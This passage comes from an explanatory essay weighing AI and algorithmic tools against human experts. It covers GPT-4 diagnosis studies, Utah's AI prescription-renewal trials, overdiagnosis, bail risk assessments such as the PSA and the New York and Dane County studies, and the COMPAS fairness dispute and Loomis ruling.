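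| | GPT-4 alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors with normal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (6 cases) | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| What to do next (5 cases) | 42% | 41% | 34% |

In the diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored almost the same as doctors without it, and 16 points below GPT-4 alone. In the second trial, GPT-4's help raised doctors' scores by about seven points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. The difference fits the meta-analysis of human-machine combinations, in which people lost the most by keeping the final say when the machine was much better than they were.

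A newer model, o1-preview, may widen the gap again. It scored 86% on the second set of cases, more than twice the score of the doctors who had used GPT-4. But Brodeur and colleagues tested the model only by itself, so it is unclear how much of its advantage a doctor using it would keep.

Doctors waste the advice partly because they trust their own first impression too much. In the study of 227 radiologists that the economist Nikhil Agarwal worked on with Rajpurkar, the radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If the same shadow misleads a radiologist and a program, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

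The radiologists had one advantage over the program because they had each patient's medical history, which improved their readings. A hospital can deal with this by giving the program the history too, or by sending it the cases in which the history rarely matters. MASAI divided the work differently, using the program's score rather than a radiologist's judgment to determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

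### Systems that decide without a clinician

A few medical systems already make decisions without needing a clinician's approval. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Staff at a family doctor's office take the photographs, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. In the 900-patient trial that the FDA relied on, the program flagged about 87% of patients with more than mild damage and cleared about 90% of the rest.

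The trial compared the program with expert graders, not with family doctors. But most family doctors do not read retinal photographs, and the FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. For those patients, the alternative to the program is often no examination. A false positive leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, while a false negative could leave the damage untreated for a year or more.

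Europe has allowed a similar arrangement for chest X-rays. ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, issues reports by itself on X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the others to radiologists.

Utah went further in January 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic begin a trial of AI prescription renewals. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process:

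1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current prescription.
2. The program checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any changes in the patient's health.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor if something looks wrong.

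The program can renew 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It cannot renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one. Patients also keep their right to sue the company, so they can hold it responsible even without a prescribing doctor.

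The agreement removes human review in stages. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The program was still in the first stage in July, when Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that doctors were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

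Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget, the program sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the program would recommend about 720 renewals, and the doctors would disagree with about 65.

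Those 65 may not all be mistakes. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation. About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

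The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence this early. A run of *n* cases without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. So 250 patients without serious harm would rule out only rates above about 1 in 80, and even 1,250 would not rule out a rate of 1 in 500. At that rate, there would be 2,000 serious injuries if the program eventually renewed a million prescriptions.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, arguing that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Utah's program divides the work much as the New Zealand insurer's does, but a wrongly approved renewal could make a patient bleed to death rather than only cost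 money, as a wrongly approved claim does.

Doctronic replies in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the program should be compared with hurried renewals rather than careful consultations. It might also be compared with no renewal, because all but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors, and patients who run out of a drug can become seriously ill. These are good reasons to try the program, but they don't show that it is more accurate than the doctors. The company's main published evidence was a study of diagnosis rather than of the renewals that the trial automates. In that study of 500 telehealth consultations, the program and the clinicians gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases.

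It is also unclear how much information the program needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the program should be required to have access to the health record held by the patient's usual doctor. A record could reveal an ulcer that the patient forgot to mention. But if most doctors renew prescriptions without such a record, requiring one would hold the program to a higher standard than the people it might replace.

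Utah has since approved a trial that gives AI more discretion. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a program from Nolla Health that can issue a patient's first prescription for acne, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. Before each new stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

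| | Diabetic eye screening (IDx-DR) | Prescription renewal (Doctronic) | First acne prescription (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Refer to a specialist or rescreen in a year | Renew an existing drug or pass to a doctor | Whether to prescribe, and what |
| **Main exclusions** | Known serious eye disease, symptoms such as blurred vision, pregnancy | Controlled substances, new drugs, changes of treatment | Patients under 18 |
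| **Doctors' checks** | None on individual results | All of the first 250 patients beforehand, the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% | Two doctors for each of the first 100 patients, one afterwards for up to 500, then 10% |

The FDA authorised the eye program after a trial, while the Utah programs are gathering most of their evidence as they treat patients. Perrone reports that the FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot. Starting with full human review makes Utah's approach safer than it sounds, as long as the doctors do not trust the automation so much that they fail to check the early cases properly.

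### When experts disagree about the diagnosis

Comparing a machine with doctors requires a reference diagnosis, which is often another doctor's opinion. Two physicians graded o1-preview's lists of diagnoses for 143 published cases. Each case had a known answer, but the physicians' scores agreed on only 84% of the cases, and they settled the other 23 by discussion.

Grading a machine against expert opinion limits what the test can show. If a panel of experts is right about 90% of scans, a perfect machine would score only 90%, because it would be marked wrong wherever the panel was mistaken. A machine that matched the panel on every scan, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Once a machine is about as good as the experts, closer agreement with them no longer shows that it is improving. This may soon be a problem in Utah, where the program already agrees with doctors about as often as doctors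 agree with each other.

To check a diagnosis, researchers can wait for a biopsy result, a later cancer or a death instead of relying on an opinion. This takes longer and costs more, which is one reason large trials like MASAI are rare.

### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* means correctly finding a disease that would never have caused any harm. Some small cancers grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. If a machine finds such a cancer and a biopsy confirms it, the finding counts as correct by the usual measures of accuracy, but the patient may undergo unnecessary surgery.

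The MASAI results show why this is hard to rule out. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that about 82 and 93 more, respectively, appeared in the next two years. If the 76 extra cancers found with AI would all otherwise have caused symptoms within that time, the AI group should have had far more than 11 fewer later cancers.

Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have caused harm, and chance differences between the two groups of women could explain part of the gap. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for *in-situ* ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the main concern about overdiagnosis. Only a much longer follow-up, ideally one that counts deaths, could show how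 many women benefited.

Sensitivity does not distinguish harmful cancers from harmless ones. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number that appear later, so each harmless cancer a program finds adds one to both the numerator and the denominator and raises its score. A developer who trained a program only to maximise sensitivity and specificity would therefore reward it for overdiagnosis.

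### Two patients with the same diagnosis

A diagnosis can also depend on the patient's values, even before anyone discusses treatment. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), Birch and colleagues criticise diagnostic programs with fixed thresholds, because patients differ in how much they mind false alarms and missed cases. Suppose two women's scans each indicate a 4% chance of cancer. One thinks a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so by the earlier formula her cut-off for having a biopsy is 2%. The other thinks it is only 10 times as bad, so her cut-off is 9%. A program that reports only "cancer suspected" or "clear" will be wrong for one of them. If it reports the 4% instead, each woman can decide according to her own values.

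Treatment makes the problem more obvious. Imagine two men of 66 with the same early prostate cancer and the same general health. They can have surgery now or have doctors monitor the cancer and operate only if it grows. The program's forecasts, invented here, are the same for both men and perfectly accurate:

| Out of 100 such men | Surgery | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Die of the cancer within 15 years | 1 | 3 |
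| Have lasting incontinence or impotence | 30 | 10 |

Suppose a death from the cancer is *d* times as bad as a lasting side effect. Measured in side effects, the total harm is then 30 + *d* with surgery and 10 + 3*d* with monitoring, so surgery is better only if *d* is above 10.

To estimate *d*, a doctor could ask each man to imagine that he already has the side effects and could take a drug that either cures them or kills him. The first man has a disabled daughter who depends on him, and he would accept at most a 1 in 50 chance of death. His *d* is therefore 50, meaning that he considers death 50 times as bad as the side effects. The second man is a mountain guide who dreads losing his work and his sex life. He would accept a chance of up to 1 in 5, so his *d* is 5.

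| | Cost of surgery | Cost of monitoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father (*d* = 50) | 80 | 160 | Surgery |
| Guide (*d* = 5) | 35 | 25 | Monitoring |

A program that ranked treatments by survival would recommend surgery to both men, which would be wrong for the guide. McDougall feared this fault in Watson for Oncology. A surgeon who thinks every cancer should be removed would make the same mistake, so the example is not a reason to prefer doctors in general.

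A program could ask the men the same question and do the sum, perhaps taking more time than a busy surgeon would. But their answers may be unstable, because few people have thought about such a gamble before. The guide might answer differently after meeting someone who had adapted to the side effects. Helping him work out what he wants is a different skill from forecasting, and the diagnostic tests in the studies above did not measure it in doctors or machines.

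This is one reason Utah's renewal program is a more modest step than its acne program. A patient who asks for another 90 days of the same blood pressure drug has usually already weighed its benefits and side effects with a doctor, but someone who needs a first acne treatment has not, and may care more about avoiding side effects than about having perfectly clear skin.

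## Bail and detention before trial

The law sets a bail judge's goals, whereas a doctor has to find out what each patient wants. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or similar official decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. Her job is not to decide whether he is guilty or to punish him. She can release him on his promise to return, known as release on recognizance, or add conditions such as regular check-ins or drug treatment. She can also set money bail, which keeps him in jail unless he pays, and in some places she can detain him outright.

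The law limits which risks a judge may weigh when deciding bail. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges in New York City base the decision on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Federal courts and most other states also let judges consider danger to the public. Bail has a clearer standard than most legal decisions, since a released defendant either returns to court without a new arrest or does not. However, this outcome is missing for the defendants judges jail.

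A risk assessment tool gives the judge a prediction based on past cases. One of the most common, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history, but not his race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of violence. Each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which nearly two-thirds of US jurisdictions used such a tool.

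### The New York estimates

The best-known evidence that a machine could beat bail judges is the New York City study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which covered about 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained a program on defendants whom judges had released, using their charges, criminal records and ages to predict who would miss court. They then ranked other defendants by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened if the court had jailed the riskiest. Defendants whom judges had jailed had no chance to miss court, so the researchers used differences between lenient and strict judges to deal with these missing outcomes.

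By their estimates, following the ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Suppose judges jail 260 of every 1,000 defendants, and 110 of those they release miss court. The first option would then mean at most about 27 fewer people missing court, and the second at most about 109 fewer people in jail.

Most of the "crime" in these figures is failure to appear in court, which is less alarming than the word suggests. But the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and the court could achieve these reductions while also reducing racial disparities.

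Much of the gain comes from the riskiest defendants. According to *Man and machine*, judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the risk range rather than focusing on the riskiest. Judges also seem to pay too much attention to the current charge. They tend to release a high-risk person accused of something minor, such as someone who often misses court dates and is caught shoplifting, and to treat a low-risk person as dangerous if the charge is serious.

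More than a few judges make these mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Because this figure is a minimum, the true share may be higher.

No New York court used the ranking, though. The estimates assume that judges would follow it in every case, but judges who are given such tools often don't follow them.

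### Judges who overrule the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happens when judges depart from a tool's advice. A large mid-Atlantic city had built the tool and used the version they studied from 2016 to early 2020. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

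A judge can keep misconduct low just by jailing a lot of people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the tool did would match its result even if the judge was stricter, so any difference had to come from ranking defendants differently.

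On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Around 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Different priorities probably explain little of the gap, although this method would be unfair to judges who were pursuing some other legitimate goal. The law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

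The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. They had about as much experience as the other judges and similar political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to come from how they used information the tool did not have.

To test this, the researchers compared each group of judges with a model of its own decisions, as Goldberg did with clinicians. The better judges outperformed their model, so the extra information was helping them. The other judges did worse than their model, which suggests the extra information was mostly noise to them.

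The weaker judges put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address and too little on warnings from court staff, for example that a defendant had threatened a witness. They also overreacted when someone in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, jailing more low-risk defendants with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they gave much more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race. The better judges cared more about mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail.

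The better judges were also more likely to order counselling or treatment for addiction, so some of their success may come from changing what defendants do rather than predicting it. A program that only ranks defendants could not reproduce that part of their success.

Under the accuracy threshold principle, the tool would replace about nine in ten judges in this city. Identifying the judges who should keep deciding is difficult, because a judge's background reveals little and a reliable record takes many cases to build. A court could make the tool's recommendation binding by default and allow only judges whose past overrides had reduced misconduct to overrule it.

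### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Officials called commissioners decided whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond (release without payment). In a random half of hearings, they and the lawyers saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. PBS Wisconsin described one hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, as the PSA recommended.

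The final results appear in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners moved towards the tool's advice. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. But the trial detected no effect on the outcomes the county hoped to improve. The share of defendants accused of a new crime was 28% with the tool and 27% without it, and violence, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

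In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data to examine whether the PSA would have done better by itself. The trial did not test the PSA deciding alone, so they calculated the range of results it could have had, given the unobserved outcomes.

Using the PSA alone would have led to cash bail in 36.5% of control-group cases, compared with 25.2% for the judge who did not see it. Substantially more people who would have behaved without cash bail would have had to pay it, and this difference was especially clear for non-white defendants. For violent crime, the PSA alone would also have made more mistakes overall than the judge.

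Whether this makes the judge better than the PSA depends on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. Here a false positive is an unnecessary demand for cash, and a false negative is misconduct by someone released on a signature bond. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if a false negative was no more than about 0.6 times as bad as a false positive. For violent crime, the limit was about 2.9. Above these ratios the data did not clearly favour either, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

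Many people would say that a violent crime is more than 2.9 times as bad as an unnecessary demand for $300. For them, the study does not settle the comparison. The study is stronger evidence against the PSA for people who worry about defendants too poor to pay, because cash bail can keep those defendants in jail for weeks.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. Current models are much more capable, but they would have the same few facts about each defendant. The model also had to decide when a risk was "too high", so its harshness may partly reflect a poor choice of cut-off.

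### Weak predictions and weak remedies

Danser and colleagues suggest that one reason the PSA made no difference is that it did not predict behaviour well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores.

Tests elsewhere have also found limited accuracy. A common measure is the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve). For new arrests, it is the probability that a randomly chosen person who is arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* reports AUCs of 0.61 for new crime and 0.66 for new violent crime in Pierce County. The Pierce County study found no significant differences by race. However, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that the PSA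 predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native Americans, and that its scores did not distinguish people likely to miss court from those likely to attend.

The other reason is that cash bail, the commissioners' main remedy, barely changed what defendants did. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The rest would act the same either way. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of who would misbehave could not have prevented much misbehavior.

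*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a court needs to predict what each defendant would do under each possible decision. Suppose two men each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut one man's risk to 10% and the other's to 38%. An ordinary risk score treats them alike, but the court has much reason to require cash bail only for the first man. For some people, bail could even raise the risk, perhaps by causing them to lose a job.

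A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from a file, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool. In cases where the PSA recommended release, they required cash bail about 80% of the time when they did not see its advice and about 72% of the time when they did. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad someone considers crime, bail itself, and bail that turns out to have been unnecessary. The worse they consider bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. In Dane County, the same scores came with advice harsher than the judge's own decisions, so a tool's effect depends partly on whom it is advising.

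### Kentucky's fading reform

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk assessment and favoured releasing defendants with low or moderate scores. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examined the results in more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime rose too. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by 2016.

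In a large Texas county, a new risk assessment policy also reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no more than two months. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that judges had rejected up to 66% of staff recommendations to release, according to *Judging Risk*. This is the opposite of automation complacency, in which people follow a tool too readily.

Criminal Legal News also reports that Kentucky judges were more likely to disregard a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. Even a tool that treated defendants of different races alike could therefore lead to unequal decisions.

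Recommendations can influence judges without telling them anything new. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even though the predictions did not. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame if they follow the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime.

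Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain defendants. They returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to contradict each other, but they compared different things:

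| Place | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Simulated ranking against judges, with equal jailing | Mainly missed court dates | Up to 24.7% fewer |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Tool's ranking against judges who could overrule it, with equal release rates | Missed court or new arrest | Tool better than 90% of judges |
| Dane County | PSA's recommendation against a judge | Missed court, new crime and violent crime, separately | PSA demanded more unnecessary cash bail |
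| Dane County | Officials with the PSA against officials without it | The same, plus jail days and racial fairness | No detectable change |
| Kentucky | Judges before and after a law requiring a tool | Releases, missed court and crime | Small increase in releases, which faded |

The studies probably differ most in how they treated strictness. In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers gave the machine the same release rate as the judges, so they compared only how well each ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with the cut-off that Dane County had chosen, which was stricter than the judge's. Raising the cut-off might remove some of the false positives, but it would not be enough if the tool ranks defendants as poorly as Danser and colleagues suspect.

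The tools also differed, since New York's program learned from a huge number of local cases, while the PSA scores defendants the same way everywhere. The mid-Atlantic tool was a simple points system like the PSA, but its accuracy was close to that of a program like New York's, so complexity may matter less than local fit.

The human decision-makers being compared with the tool may matter just as much. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Dane County's commissioners heard from lawyers on both sides, so they had more chance to learn useful information that the PSA left out. They were also a small group, and might have resembled the 10% of judges who beat the tool in the other city.

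The New York figures assume that the court always follows the machine's ranking, while in Kentucky and the Dane County trial people could disregard the advice. A tool that changes few decisions will have small effects, even if its predictions are excellent. The New York result is therefore a reason to try replacing the human decision, at least in an experiment, but it is a poor guide to what a county will gain by giving its judges a score.

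### Jailing people for what they might do

A more accurate machine would not settle whether a court may jail someone for a crime he might commit. Julia Dressel, a computer scientist who has studied risk tools, told Yale Scientific that "we shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial".

To detain someone before trial, the state needs a reason beyond the predicted risk that he will commit a crime. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of committing a violent crime in the next six months, and the police have arrested one of them for shoplifting. Almost nobody thinks the state may jail the other man because of that risk. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson has argued that an accusation, which the law presumes to be false, does not justify treating a defendant differently from an equally dangerous person who has not been accused. If she is right, raising the prediction's accuracy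 from 70% to 90% would not give the state the further reason it needs.

The US Supreme Court took a different view in 1987, when it upheld the federal law that allows detention for dangerousness. It held that such detention protects the public rather than punishing the defendant, so the presumption of innocence does not rule it out. Quarantine is a useful comparison because a person with a dangerous infection can lose their liberty without having done anything wrong. But quarantine is easiest to defend when it is brief and comfortable and the state replaces lost wages. Detention in an American jail is rarely like that, so anyone who defends it by comparing it to quarantine should want much better conditions for people awaiting trial.

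Accuracy does affect how many harmless people detention would harm. The difficulty is greatest for violence, because it is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that this places structural limits on how accurate risk assessment can be. The limit follows from a standard formula:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the share of violent people the tool flags divided by the share of everyone else it flags. In the Dane County data, about 5% of defendants were accused of a new violent crime, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a tool flags half of the people who would be violent and a tenth of the rest. Its likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds after a flag are 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. If the court jailed everyone flagged out of 1,000 defendants, it would jail 25 people who would have been violent and 95 who would not. The likelihood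 ratio would have to be 19 for a flag to mean even a 50% chance of violence.

Defenders of risk tools reply that judges already detain people based on predictions. Banning the tools would leave the decision to a judge's private estimate and would not by itself free anyone. If the New York figures are right, a court that followed the tool could jail far fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

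This is a good reply to someone who would keep detention but forbid the tool, but not to Dressel, who would also stop judges from detaining people based on their own predictions. If such detention is wrong, a better tool lets courts wrong fewer people, which improves the practice without justifying it. The tool might also make the practice harder to end by making it look scientific. However, an official cut-off makes the trade-off public. A legislature that ordered detention at a 21% risk of violence would be openly choosing to jail about four people who would not have been violent for each one who would, whereas a judge never has to put a number on a private estimate.

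Detaining someone to make sure he comes to court is easier to justify, because he already has a duty to attend. But many people who miss a court date probably forgot it or had no way to get there, and for them a reminder or a bus ticket would be more proportionate than jail.

Some places have avoided individual predictions for minor cases. Harris County has released most people accused of misdemeanours without cash bail since a 2019 settlement. A court upheld the policy in 2026 (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). Kentucky ran a programme that automatically released people accused of low-level offences. Albright (2025) found that it cut the total time people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance.

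For each additional missed court date, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail. If the increase in rearrests was real, they spent about 120 fewer days there for each additional rearrest. The median respondent in Stevenson and Mayson's survey thought a month in jail was as bad as an aggravated assault, so by that standard the programme was worthwhile even if every additional rearrest was for an assault that would not otherwise have happened.

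Kentucky released these people without requiring a judge or a machine to predict anything about them. But few legislatures would automatically release a man accused of trying to kill his former partner. In a case like his, somebody has to estimate the danger, and a court that refuses to use the more accurate estimate owes both him and his former partner an explanation.

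## Predicting reoffending and setting sentences

When judges choose a sentence, they often use a forecast of whether the defendant will commit another crime. Researchers can partly check these forecasts by seeing who is arrested again, although prison limits what offenders can do and an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. They cannot check the sentence itself this way, because no later event would show that a burglar given 18 months should have been given 14.

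People easily confuse predicting reoffending with setting a sentence, because a risk score can look like a recommendation. Suppose two men commit identical burglaries, and a perfectly calibrated tool gives one a 20% risk of reoffending and the other a 60% risk. Somebody still has to decide whether the second man should serve longer, and how much longer. A judge who cares only about preventing crime might add years to his sentence, while one who thinks the punishment should fit the crime might add nothing.

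### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

COMPAS, the American risk tool at the centre of the 2016 dispute about fairness, dates from the 1990s and belongs to the company Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask a defendant 137 questions after his arrest, such as how many of his friends take illegal drugs and whether his parents have ever been to prison. The software produces scores from 1 to 10, where 1–4 is low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. The question about parents may well improve a forecast, but nobody is to blame for what their parents did, so the answer seems a bad reason for a longer sentence.

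In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. These are its results for Black and white defendants over two years, counting a medium or high score as a flag:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
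| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's journalists called the tool biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. The company, then named Northpointe, replied that defendants with those scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, as the bottom row shows. Both sides had their figures right, and because the base rates differ, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both. The base rates in the top row may be misleading. Thomsen points out that if police arrest members of minorities more readily, arrest records will exaggerate how often members of minorities reoffend.

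Neither side compared COMPAS with the judges who would decide without it, whose errors might have been even more unequal.

The Wisconsin ruling that Green criticised also concerned COMPAS. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that the score described people like him rather than him as an individual.

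The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Each report must also carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned its treatment of minorities. Under these limits, it seems a judge at a sentencing hearing can use a score only to choose the conditions of supervision.

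Keeping the formula secret would be easier to defend if it predicted much better than a public one. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's rule of thumb that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an understandable one performs as well. An understandable model does seem to perform as well as COMPAS.

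### Untrained people against the tool

Lin and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Julia Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested COMPAS against people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

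The better-known result is that people were more accurate than COMPAS, by 67% to 65%. The 67% comes from taking a majority vote of the 20 people who read each description, which improves accuracy because some of their mistakes cancel out. Under the accuracy threshold principle, COMPAS should therefore replace a single reader, and a panel of 20 should replace COMPAS. But the two-point lead is small enough to be due to chance, and no court can assign 20 people to every forecast.

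Dressel and Farid also matched the tool's accuracy with a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Loomis could have checked such a formula by hand. Two other papers help explain why so little information was enough. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* finds that criminal history, age and gender are among the strongest predictors of offending, and *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of prediction models, finds that simple models do about as well as complex ones.

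The participants' errors also differed by race, even though the descriptions they read left it out. They wrongly flagged 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white defendants who did not. The figures for COMPAS were 40% and 25%. Previous convictions are more common among the Black defendants in these data, so predictions based on them, whether made by people or software, will tend to produce a gap of this kind.

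Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. When they changed the conditions, algorithms did better than people on three other sets of data. One change was to withhold immediate feedback. Such feedback probably helps people by showing them how common reoffending is. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants will reoffend, and someone who doesn't know this flags the 50 who look most dangerous. Even if that person ranks the defendants perfectly, they flag 40 too many and are only 60% accurate.

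Algorithms also did better than people when both had a longer list of risk factors. A detailed case file may therefore give a judge less of an advantage than it seems.

These participants were not judges, so the experiments do not give a value of *p*<sub>H</sub> for any real court. But Viljoen and colleagues' review of 31 studies also favoured the tools over unaided judgment, so a locally tested tool probably predicts reoffending better than most judges do. It may still not predict very well, since the typical AUC in the studies that *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* reviewed was 0.74, and guessing would give 0.5. As with Covid tests, a court would need to know the tool's error profile before switching to it.

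### Three tests for a sentencing program

Courts in Malaysia have used software that recommends sentences for rape and drug possession, and China's government has said it wants AI to help with judicial decisions, including sentencing. Ryberg asks how anyone could tell whether such software recommends good sentences. He writes about choosing between two programs, but a court choosing between a program and a judge would have the same problem. To isolate this problem, he supposes that engineers have already dealt with bias, secrecy and cost.

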